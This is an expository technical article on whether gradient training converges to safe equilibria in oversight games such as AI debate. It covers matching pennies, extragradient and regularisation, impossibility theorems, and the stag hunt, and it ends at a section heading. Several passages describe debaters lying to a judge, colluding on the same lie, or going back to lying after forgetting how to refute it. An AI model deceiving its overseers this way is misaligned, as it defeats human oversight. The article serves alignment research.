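# Whether safe equilibria can be reached by gradient-based training

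## What a safe equilibrium is, and why its existence does not settle training

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems correct feedback on work that people cannot easily check. Several proposals turn training into a game. For instance, two models argue before a judge, or one model writes a proof and another looks for mistakes. The designers set the rules so that neither model can gain from dishonesty once both play well. The mathematics behind these proposals usually concerns an equilibrium, a state of play that no player has a reason to leave. Training usually consists of gradient descent, which changes a model's numerical parameters in many small steps, and a theorem about the equilibrium does not establish where those steps end. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist without the debaters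 being able to find it, and that most earlier theory of debate analysed the game but ignored the learning.

### Games and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, has players, a set of strategies for each player, and numerical payoffs to each player for every combination of strategies. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Small games can be written as a table, like the one below from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

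| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. If the row player plays Up, the column player's best response is Left, which gives them a payoff of 1, while Right gives them 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is Up with Left, because Up gives the row player one point more than Down whatever the column player does.

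The result changes if one player commits first and the other then responds as well as it can. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the row player commits to Down, the column player does best with Right, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. If the row player instead commits to choosing at random, with slightly more than half the probability on Down, it gets close to 2.5 on average. Announcing Down without being bound to it achieves nothing, because the row player would then want to switch back to Up and the column player knows this.

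In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors when a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep the first from exceeding. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and both players mix the three throws equally. Nash and Stackelberg strategies also coincide in these games, as Conitzer points out, so a player does no worse by committing to the right mixture first.

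Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so two looser notions are useful. An approximate equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a stated small amount by changing only their own strategy. If both players throw rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each, either could gain at most 0.04 points a round, by switching to paper. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium play. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of one point a round. In large games nobody can compute the best response, so *NashPG* (2025) estimates exploitability by freezing the strategy and training a new opponent from scratch to beat it. Apart from sampling noise, such an estimate can only be too low, because a better-trained opponent might have won more.

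"Safe equilibrium" is not a standard term in game theory. Here it means an equilibrium in which the trained system behaves as its overseers want, for example by answering truthfully or leaving an opponent nothing to exploit. A Nash equilibrium need not be safe in this sense. Two debaters who tell the same lie to a judge who cannot believe the truth, for instance, are in equilibrium.

### What training does to the weights

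A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers. In gradient-based training, a program calculates which direction to change each weight to improve a score, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Policy gradient methods apply this to behaviour. The model acts, some process scores the result, and the update makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. These methods therefore cannot reinforce a good move until the model happens to try it. In a game, each player's update improves its play against the opponent's current strategy, but the opponent is changing too.

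*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training a model against copies or past versions of itself. A common method freezes one player while the other adapts, then swaps the roles. With this method, a player can overfit to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, a well-known weakness described in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

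According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policy gradients with added regularisation, a penalty that steadies the strategies, reach an approximate equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states, such as its square or cube. This is a strong guarantee for a game small enough to write down, but in a debate between language models, every possible partial transcript is a separate state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are more possible transcripts of twenty pieces than atoms in the observable universe.

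The word "strategy" also covers more here than in rock-paper-scissors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the relevant equilibrium is over model weights or policies, because one set of weights determines how the model plays every debate on every question. The debaters are not at equilibrium if either could raise its average payoff by switching to another reachable set of weights.

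### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game used as the running example here. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the developers can skip the debate and take the answer directly.

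Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not all the considerations for and against each place. That line is informative because an opponent playing optimally would have steered it towards the answer's weakest point, so an answer that survives it would probably have survived other lines of argument.

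Irving and colleagues argue that honest play wins if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is their central claim, and they treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They draw two further, separate hopes from it. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth convincingly. The second is that some version of gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it.

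A two-step debate illustrates the logic without involving human psychology. The question is whether a grid of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, with a tick or a cross in every cell, has a row that is all ticks. The judge has time to check only one cell. Alice argues for "yes" by naming a row, then Bob argues for "no" by naming a column. The judge checks the cell where they meet, and Alice wins if it holds a tick. If a row of all ticks exists, Alice names it and wins whichever column Bob picks. If none exists, whatever row Alice names contains a cross, and Bob wins by naming that cross's column. Under optimal play, the judge therefore gets the correct answer by checking one of the million cells.

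Now suppose Bob chooses columns at random, as an untrained model might, and the fullest row has a single cross. The equilibrium is unchanged and still honest, but Alice wins 999 debates in 1,000 while arguing for the false answer, and a policy gradient makes that behaviour more likely. Bob gets a useful training signal only in the one debate in 1,000 where he happens to choose the right column.

In symbols, Alice wins the grid debate exactly when there is an x such that for all y the judge's check H(x, y) is true. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in the length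 of the question, however long the computation runs. The proof takes only a few lines because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question has a formula of this alternating shape.

Counting primes illustrates its reach. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some 100-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the two repeat the process. After about a hundred rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

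The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies, not as forecasts of what trained models will do. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of an astronomically large range contains the false count. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, took up this weakness. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation, provided the original problem has a solution that extensive human checking could verify. Their result brings honest play within the range of a real computer, though it still describes a strategy and not a way of learning one. (Arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate are a separate obstacle, which prover–estimator debate is meant to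 remove.)

### What the 2018 experiment tested

The paper's one machine experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image, and they took turns revealing a total of four or six non-black pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. If the liar could change its claimed digit during the game, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

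Gradient descent trained only the judge. A Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favours the promising ones, chose every pixel for the debaters, using 10,000 simulations per move and unrestricted access to the judge. Irving and colleagues say that this models the limiting case of debaters with no generalisation error. The experiment is therefore evidence about who wins when both sides play close to optimally, but it did not test whether training would produce such play.

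It also shows the honest side losing on about one image in nine. Some of that may be search noise, since the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. Averaging over repeated games to reduce the noise raised the honest side's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9%. But the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which looks more like a weakness in the rules. An honest debater could refute a false 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to show only non-black pixels, so on images like these the lie wins more reliably as both debaters play better.

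The researchers left the question of whether debate works in practice to experiments. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, states that there is no guarantee of reaching optimal play or correct statements. Others have since trained language models to debate, with gains in accuracy, although *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

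### Four questions

The claim that a game "has a safe equilibrium" tends to run several issues together. They come apart as follows.

1. Does a safe equilibrium exist?
2. Are all the equilibria safe?
3. Can any feasible computation find one?
4. Does a given training method reach it from realistic starting weights within its budget?

Existence is the easiest property of a safe equilibrium to establish. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, so a proof has to show that one of them is safe. The PSPACE theorem shows this for debaters without computational limits and a judge who makes no errors.

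A game with a safe equilibrium may also have unsafe ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so neither has reason to prefer one over another, but the players may behave very differently from one equilibrium to another. Near-equilibria matter too, because training will at best end close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters slightly short of optimal play would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

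Whether an equilibrium can feasibly be computed depends heavily on the type of game. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. When the players' interests are only partly opposed, finding even one equilibrium is intractable unless the complexity classes P and PPAD are equal. Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, but its payoff table is far too large to write down.

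Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium by arguing that players will eventually reach it, however hard it is to calculate. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that after seven decades of proposals, nobody knows a learning rule that needs little computation at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games from all starting points. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games no rule in a broad class converges to the set of equilibria, under a strict definition of convergence. The same is true, in some games, of approximate equilibria in which a player could still gain about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

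These results bear only indirectly on training. The impossibility proof covers rules that are deterministic and have no memory, whereas policy gradients rely on random sampling and self-play often keeps a pool of old opponents. Biggar and colleagues also observe that a rule which moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium does converge, but computing its first step is as hard as computing the equilibrium. Some learning rules do succeed in special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. So general theory neither rules out success in debate training nor guarantees it. Irving and colleagues described one way debate training could go wrong even if the equilibrium is perfectly safe. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies, but with no lies left to expose, they lose that skill. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

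## Matching pennies, where gradient training circles the only equilibrium

When debaters forget how to expose lies, lying works again, and training goes in a circle. The same thing happens in matching pennies, one of the simplest games. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins a point from the column player if the coins match and loses a point if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
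|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player who favours either side can be exploited. If the column player shows heads 75% of the time, a row player who always shows heads wins half a point a round on average. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads half the time at random. This equilibrium is safe because neither player can exploit the other.

Let p be the row player's probability of heads and q the column player's. The row player's average payoff is 4pq − 2p − 2q + 1, which factors into (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Substituting y = 2p − 1 and x = 2q − 1 gives f(x, y) = xy, where each variable runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads) and 0 means even odds. The column player chooses x to minimize f, and the row player chooses y to maximize it.

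### Why the gradient goes round

The slope of xy in the x direction is y, and its slope in the y direction is x. If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same moment, the new values are:

- new x = x − hy
- new y = y + hx

Suppose the column player starts by showing heads too often. The row player shifts towards heads to match. The column player then shifts towards tails, passes even odds and keeps going, because the row player still favours heads. Soon the row player shifts to tails too, and the sequence repeats with heads and tails swapped.

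The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h², wherever the players are, so the chase does not close in on the equilibrium. With h = 0.1, the players circle it once in about 63 steps, and their distance from it grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. The distance keeps growing until one player reaches −1 or 1 and can go no further.

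Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same stretch of the path, and the distance from the equilibrium still grows by 5%. In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The rate of change of x² + y² is then −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at their starting distance. Taking turns does not help much either. If the row player reacts to the column player's new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − hxy stays constant, and the path is a slightly flattened circle.

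### What average play guarantees

The players never reach the equilibrium at the centre, but their average position comes close. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = 0 and take 100 steps of size 0.1, they finish 0.164 from the equilibrium, while their average position over the run is only 0.026 from it.

This follows from a general theorem about zero-sum games. A player's regret is the total that the best fixed strategy would have earned, minus what the player actually earned. In no-regret learning, regret per round tends to zero whatever the opponents do, and gradient steps achieve this if they shrink at a suitable rate. Suppose both players have an average regret of at most ε, and the row player has earned an average of v per round. Then no row strategy can earn more than v + ε per round against the column player's average strategy, since otherwise the row player's average regret would exceed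 ε. By the same argument, the row player's average strategy earns at least v − ε against any column strategy. If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, so these strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

Outside two-player zero-sum games the guarantee is weaker. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) restates the classical result that the average joint play in these games approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' actions, which may be correlated. No player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, drawing one of the six untied pairs of throws at random is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player breaks even on average and would also break even with any fixed throw.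 It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player told to throw paper can infer that the opponent has rock or scissors, and would do better on average by throwing rock.

The coarse correlated equilibria of a game include all its Nash equilibria, but they can also include other outcomes. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points to games with a coarse correlated equilibrium made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that some alternative beats whatever the other players do. Even if a designer has proved that the Nash equilibria of a three-player training game are safe, no-regret learning alone does not guarantee that what the players learn is safe.

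Even in zero-sum games, the theorem concerns a mixture of behaviours that developers seldom deploy. Playing this mixture means storing many snapshots of the model during training and drawing one at random for each round. Averaging the snapshots' weights would take less storage, but it gives a different strategy. For example, if a single weight w sets the probability of heads to 1/(1 + e^(−w)), a snapshot with w = 4 shows heads 98% of the time and one with w = −2 shows heads 12% of the time. A random draw between them shows heads 55% of the time, while a model with their average weight, w = 1, shows heads 73% of the time.

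With hidden layers, the mismatch can be total. For example, a network with two hidden units can output its input unchanged if one unit passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs. Swapping the units doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it changes their incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. Averaging the two versions gives incoming weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

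Most developers deploy the last iterate, the model as it stands when training stops. If every near-equilibrium of a debate game is honest, snapshots that lie can make up only a small share of the average play, but the final snapshot may still be one of them.

### Circling in larger games

Neither the small size of matching pennies, with two actions per player, nor the crudeness of plain gradient steps explains the circling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a family of no-regret methods called "follow the regularised leader", in which the learner adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty. The penalty usually discourages extreme strategies. One choice of penalty gives a form of gradient ascent, and another gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies an action's probability by a factor that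 grows with its payoff.

They proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof tracks a cloud of possible starting points. In coordinates given by the accumulated payoff differences between actions, the cloud keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. A second quantity, analogous to x² + y² in matching pennies, stays constant and keeps the cloud from escaping to infinity. A theorem Poincaré published in 1890 then implies that almost every path returns.

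If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually give up the actions that appear in no equilibrium, and afterwards cycle among the rest. They are sure to settle only when the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomisation. All this time their average regret falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. Low regret is therefore no evidence that the players have stopped circling. (Researchers who trained language models to debate checked for cycling directly.)

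*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended the negative result beyond zero-sum games to finite games with any number of players. It showed that under follow the regularised leader, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, meaning that players who start close enough stay close and converge. In a strict equilibrium, any player would do worse by changing strategy alone. This rules out randomising, because a player mixes two actions at equilibrium only if they give the same payoff.

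This matters more for some safety games than for others. An inspector with time to audit one record in a hundred has to choose at random, or the person being inspected will learn which records are never checked. A debater, by contrast, can give the true answer every time. But honest debate need not be a strict equilibrium, because an honest argument may have many equally good wordings. Learning could then drift harmlessly among these wordings, and the theorem does not rule out that the set of them is stable as a whole.

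Both theorems assume continuous time and exact knowledge of the payoffs, and the second also needs a technical condition that almost all games satisfy. Discrete steps generally make things worse, and Flokas and colleagues cite proofs that these methods then move away from equilibrium in zero-sum games and can even behave chaotically. A more serious restriction is that both theorems treat a strategy as a list of probabilities that the learner can adjust one by one, whereas changing one weight in a neural network shifts its behaviour in many situations at once. So neither theorem covers neural networks, though they make it hard to argue that a network should converge because simpler learners do.

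### Three ways to pull play inward

Each player in matching pennies responds to where the opponent is now, and by the time the step is complete the opponent has moved. The extragradient method corrects for this by looking ahead. Both players first take a trial step, to x − hy and y + hx. They then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradient at the trial point:

- new x = x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy
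- new y = y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx

Squaring and adding the new values cancels the cross terms again, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − h²)² + h², or 1 − h² + h⁴. This factor is less than one for any h between 0 and 1, so the players spiral inwards. With h = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance to 61% of its starting value, whereas plain gradient steps would increase it to 164%. The method approximates an ideal one, the proximal point method, in which each player uses the gradient at the point where the step will end. Each step of that method would divide the squared distance by exactly 1 + h².

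Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic gradient methods need only one, because they estimate the next gradient from the last two. Each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that an opponent who has been moving towards heads will continue to do so. For step sizes below one half, this method also converges in matching pennies. With h = 0.1, it soon multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 0.990 per step, almost the same as extragradient.

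Both corrections are small, and noise can outweigh them. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) note in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that with randomly sampled gradients, these methods no longer converge reliably, even in games like xy, unless the user takes steps such as reducing the noise or adjusting the step sizes. Policy gradients always have this noise because they learn from sampled play.

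The third approach, regularisation, changes the game by penalising each player for straying from some reference strategy. In matching pennies, suppose the column player's penalty is (τ/2)x² and the row player's is (τ/2)y², where τ sets the strength. Gradient steps then multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − hτ)² + h². If τ equals h, the updates are exactly those of extragradient, so in this game looking ahead is equivalent to adding a small penalty for distance from the centre.

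When the equilibrium differs from the reference strategy, extragradient still pulls towards the equilibrium, but regularisation pulls towards the reference strategy. Suppose a match on heads pays 2 points instead of 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. At the new equilibrium, both players show heads 40% of the time. With τ = 0.25 and the penalty still centred on even odds, play instead converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, where the column player shows heads 38.5% of the time and the row player 42.3%. A best-responding opponent could then take about 0.05 points a round more from the row player than if the row player showed heads 40% of the time.

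The penalty usually takes one of two forms. An entropy bonus rewards players for randomising, while a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty penalises differences between their action probabilities and those of a reference policy. When developers train language models, the reference is typically the model before training, so the penalty favours that model's existing behaviour, including any that the training was meant to remove. Gradually weakening the penalty reduces this bias but also weakens the inward pull. Developers can instead let play settle, make the result the new reference and repeat. Regularised self-play reached a strong standard at the board game Stratego this way.

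### Why no method works for every game

Looking ahead solves matching pennies. Several theorems show that no such trick can solve all games, but they rest on quite different assumptions.

The oldest of them comes from Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most gradient training in games is uncoupled, since each model learns from its own reward. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among small variations on a single game with one equilibrium.

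One example has three players, each choosing between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays 50–50. A very slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that player 1 plays 51–49 while the others still play 50–50. A rule that always converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1 at rest at 51–49 in the original game when the others play 50–50, even though that is not an equilibrium. The same holds for every small deviation and for each player. Because no player corrects their own deviation, a small cloud of strategies around the equilibrium keeps its volume, at least to a first approximation. It would have to shrink for the players to converge.

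The theorem assumes a smooth, deterministic rule in continuous time that depends only on the current strategies and converges to the equilibrium exponentially. It does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because there a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. It therefore doesn't rule out convergence in debate between two models with opposed rewards, but this exemption does not cover training games with three players or partly shared rewards. Rules that use randomness and memory also fall outside the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, found that random experimentation and recall of the last two rounds are enough to reach a non-randomised equilibrium with certainty in the long run, if one exists. However, these procedures search blindly, and searching a language model's strategies that way would take far too long.

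The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues covers even learning rules that use the other players' payoffs. In a certain two-player game with three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop inside the space of all strategies. A continuous rule that led every starting point to this loop would in effect shrink a solid space with no holes onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing the space. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, which has no hole, so this theorem, too, does not apply to two-player debate. It also treats strategies as lists of probabilities, as Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player example does, and does not directly cover neural networks.

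### Hardness once the payoffs are curved

The exemption for zero-sum games depends on the shape of f. In matching pennies, f is a straight line in either x or y when the other is fixed. More generally, the standard theory requires f to be convex for the minimising player (bowl-shaped, with no dips other than the lowest one) and concave for the maximising player. Games in which players choose probabilities meet this requirement. If players choose the weights of neural networks, the payoff is generally neither convex nor concave, even when the underlying game is zero-sum.

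Such a game may have no equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f = (x − y)², where each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. The minimiser does best by matching the maximiser's number, but the maximiser can then gain by moving away. The paper therefore considers local equilibria, where neither player can improve by more than ε through a small move. If the permitted move is small enough and f is smooth, a local equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

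PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist, for the same reason that a path must end somewhere in an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Even if you know where the path starts, you may have to follow it a very long way to find its end. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without assuming that P and PPAD are different, that any method that can only query the values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. When a single player is minimising a function, the number of queries needed to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

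Matching pennies shows why single-player and two-player training differ. When one network descends its loss, each small step lowers the loss, so training can never return to an earlier point and must eventually run out of room to improve. When two players push f in opposite directions, no quantity has to keep falling. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a resting point of single-player descent is both a fixed-point problem and a local search, whereas the two-player version is only a fixed-point problem, with no measure of progress to follow.

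Their paper also removed the main objection to the earlier theorem, which was that the proof by Daskalakis and colleagues needed joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other is allowed to do. Hardly any training setups have such constraints, and they can make the problem hard even for payoffs that are otherwise easy. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness under joint constraints for bilinear functions, the family to which xy belongs. Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player picks numbers between 0 and 1, independently of the other. This covers two networks whose weights must stay within fixed bounds, provided the payoff is a smooth function of the weights.

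These theorems cover a class of problems wide enough to include neural networks. But they are worst-case results about functions built to encode a hard search, and nobody has shown that debate training resembles those functions. Finding the best possible weights for a single network is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains single networks very well. The hardness results rule out a general proof that some efficient method always reaches a local equilibrium, so any guarantee for debate has to use something particular about debate. Reaching a local equilibrium would also guarantee little, since both debaters may be misleading the judge even when neither can improve by small changes.

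Hsieh and colleagues showed that adding a small term to matching pennies can make the repairs fail. Their game is f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with x and y now free to take any value. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate over a circle of radius r is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive for small circles, negative for large ones and zero when r² = 4/3. Play therefore approaches a loop near that circle from inside and outside. Both gradients vanish only at the origin, and the players move away from it. Even with ε = 0.01, extragradient with shrinking steps ends up on the loop too, because its inward pull fades as the steps get smaller.

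A second example is more worrying for anyone relying on a safe equilibrium, because players can miss the equilibrium even though it is stable. Its basin of attraction is small and surrounded by a loop that repels players on both sides. Players who start near the equilibrium converge to it, but those who start outside the loop are pushed away and end up on another loop further out. In these examples, averaging over the whole run produced a point that was not a solution, and Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step sizes, also failed.

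The general theorem behind the examples allows noisy gradients and functions that are neither convex nor concave, so it is closer to practice than most of the results above. It assumes that the payoff and its gradient vary smoothly, that the noise averages to zero, that step sizes shrink towards zero and that the gradients do not keep pushing players towards infinity. Networks can meet the smoothness conditions, but the examples have two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues do not settle whether such loops occur in large-scale training.

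### Where guarantees stood in 2026

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, by Cai and Zheng (2026), is a good measure of how far the positive theory has come. They consider a language model that writes k responses to a prompt and lets the user pick a favourite. They want a random user to prefer their favourite of the k to any rival model's single response with probability at least k/(k + 1), the highest rate anyone can guarantee in general. They define a game among k + 1 copies of the model, in which each copy wins if its response beats all the others. If it is a Nash equilibrium for every copy to play the same strategy, that strategy meets the target.

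With k = 1, this is a two-player game with opposed interests, in which two copies compete to write the response people prefer. No-regret algorithms solve it efficiently, and some provably converge in the last iterate. For larger k, Cai and Zheng report that no-regret self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium.

They instead prove three results about training. The first is that if all the copies follow the same gradient-ascent rule and training converges, it converges to a symmetric equilibrium. This result doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

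The second is a guarantee for average play. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the developer can draw one stored snapshot at random, generate all k responses from it and be within ε of the target. Halving the error takes four times as many snapshots. The developer has to keep them all, and averaging their weights does not give the same guarantee.

The third is a last-iterate result, which Cai and Zheng obtain by replacing the many-player game with a two-player one. Each side has a single strategy. The model draws k independent responses from its strategy, and the opponent draws one or more from its own. For a broad class of user preferences, the payoff is then concave for the model and convex for the opponent, which avoids the problems of curved payoffs. The algorithm repeatedly solves a regularised version of the game, and its strategy converges to a solution without the need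 to store old snapshots. But the theorem assumes a finite list of possible responses, whose probabilities the algorithm can set individually, and a starting policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the solution does. It also guarantees convergence only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. Cai and Zheng propose a version for language models that estimates the gradient from sampled responses and updates the network's weights. The theorem does not cover those weight updates, and Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on a language model.

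## The stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where several equilibria compete

Plain gradient training never settles in matching pennies, but in other games it quickly settles at an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another one. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

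| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag is one equilibrium, and both hunting hare is another. An overseer who cared about both players would want the first, so it represents the safe equilibrium here. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is better only if q is above 3/4. There is a third equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag with probability 3/4, but it is unstable.

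### Which starting points lead to stag

Let p1 and p2 be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. Player 1's average payoff is 4p1p2 + 3(1 − p1), which has a slope of 4p2 − 3 in p1. If both players take gradient steps of size h, the new values are:

- new p1 = p1 + h(4p2 − 3)
- new p2 = p2 + h(4p1 − 3)

Adding the two lines shows that each step multiplies the gap between p1 + p2 and 1.5 by 1 + 4h. Subtracting them shows that each step multiplies p1 − p2 by 1 − 4h. With small steps, p1 and p2 therefore move closer together while their sum moves away from 1.5. If the sum starts above 1.5, both players end up hunting stag, and if it starts below, both end up hunting hare. Stopping the probabilities at 0 and 1 does not change which outcome they reach.

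An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the basin of joint stag is a triangle in one corner of the unit square, with two sides of length one half, so its area is one eighth. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly, seven in eight pairs of learners end up with hare.

The boundary depends on how the learner represents its strategy. A neural network usually adjusts weights, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. With two actions and one weight w, the softmax is the earlier formula 1/(1 + e^(−w)). In the limit of small steps, p1 then changes at the rate p1²(1 − p1)²(4p2 − 3), which is very slow when p1 is close to 0 or 1.

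Suppose player 1 starts with a 0.4 probability of choosing stag and player 2 with 0.95. Under plain gradient ascent on the probabilities, player 2 moves away from stag faster than player 1 moves toward it, and both end up with hare. With softmax weights, player 2 at first moves at about one fifteenth of player 1's speed, so player 1 has time to pass 3/4 and both end up with stag. Numerical integration shows that the basin for joint stag covers about 20% of all starting points with softmax weights, compared with 12.5% under plain gradient ascent. Under multiplicative weights, again with small steps, it covers about 16%. Only the learning rule differs between the three cases; the game and its equilibria are the same. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses basin sizes to calculate how well learners do on average, which cannot be determined from a list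 of equilibria alone.

Drawing starting strategies uniformly also overstates how often training reaches stag. Untrained networks often start with both players near even odds, and from there all three methods lead to hare.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

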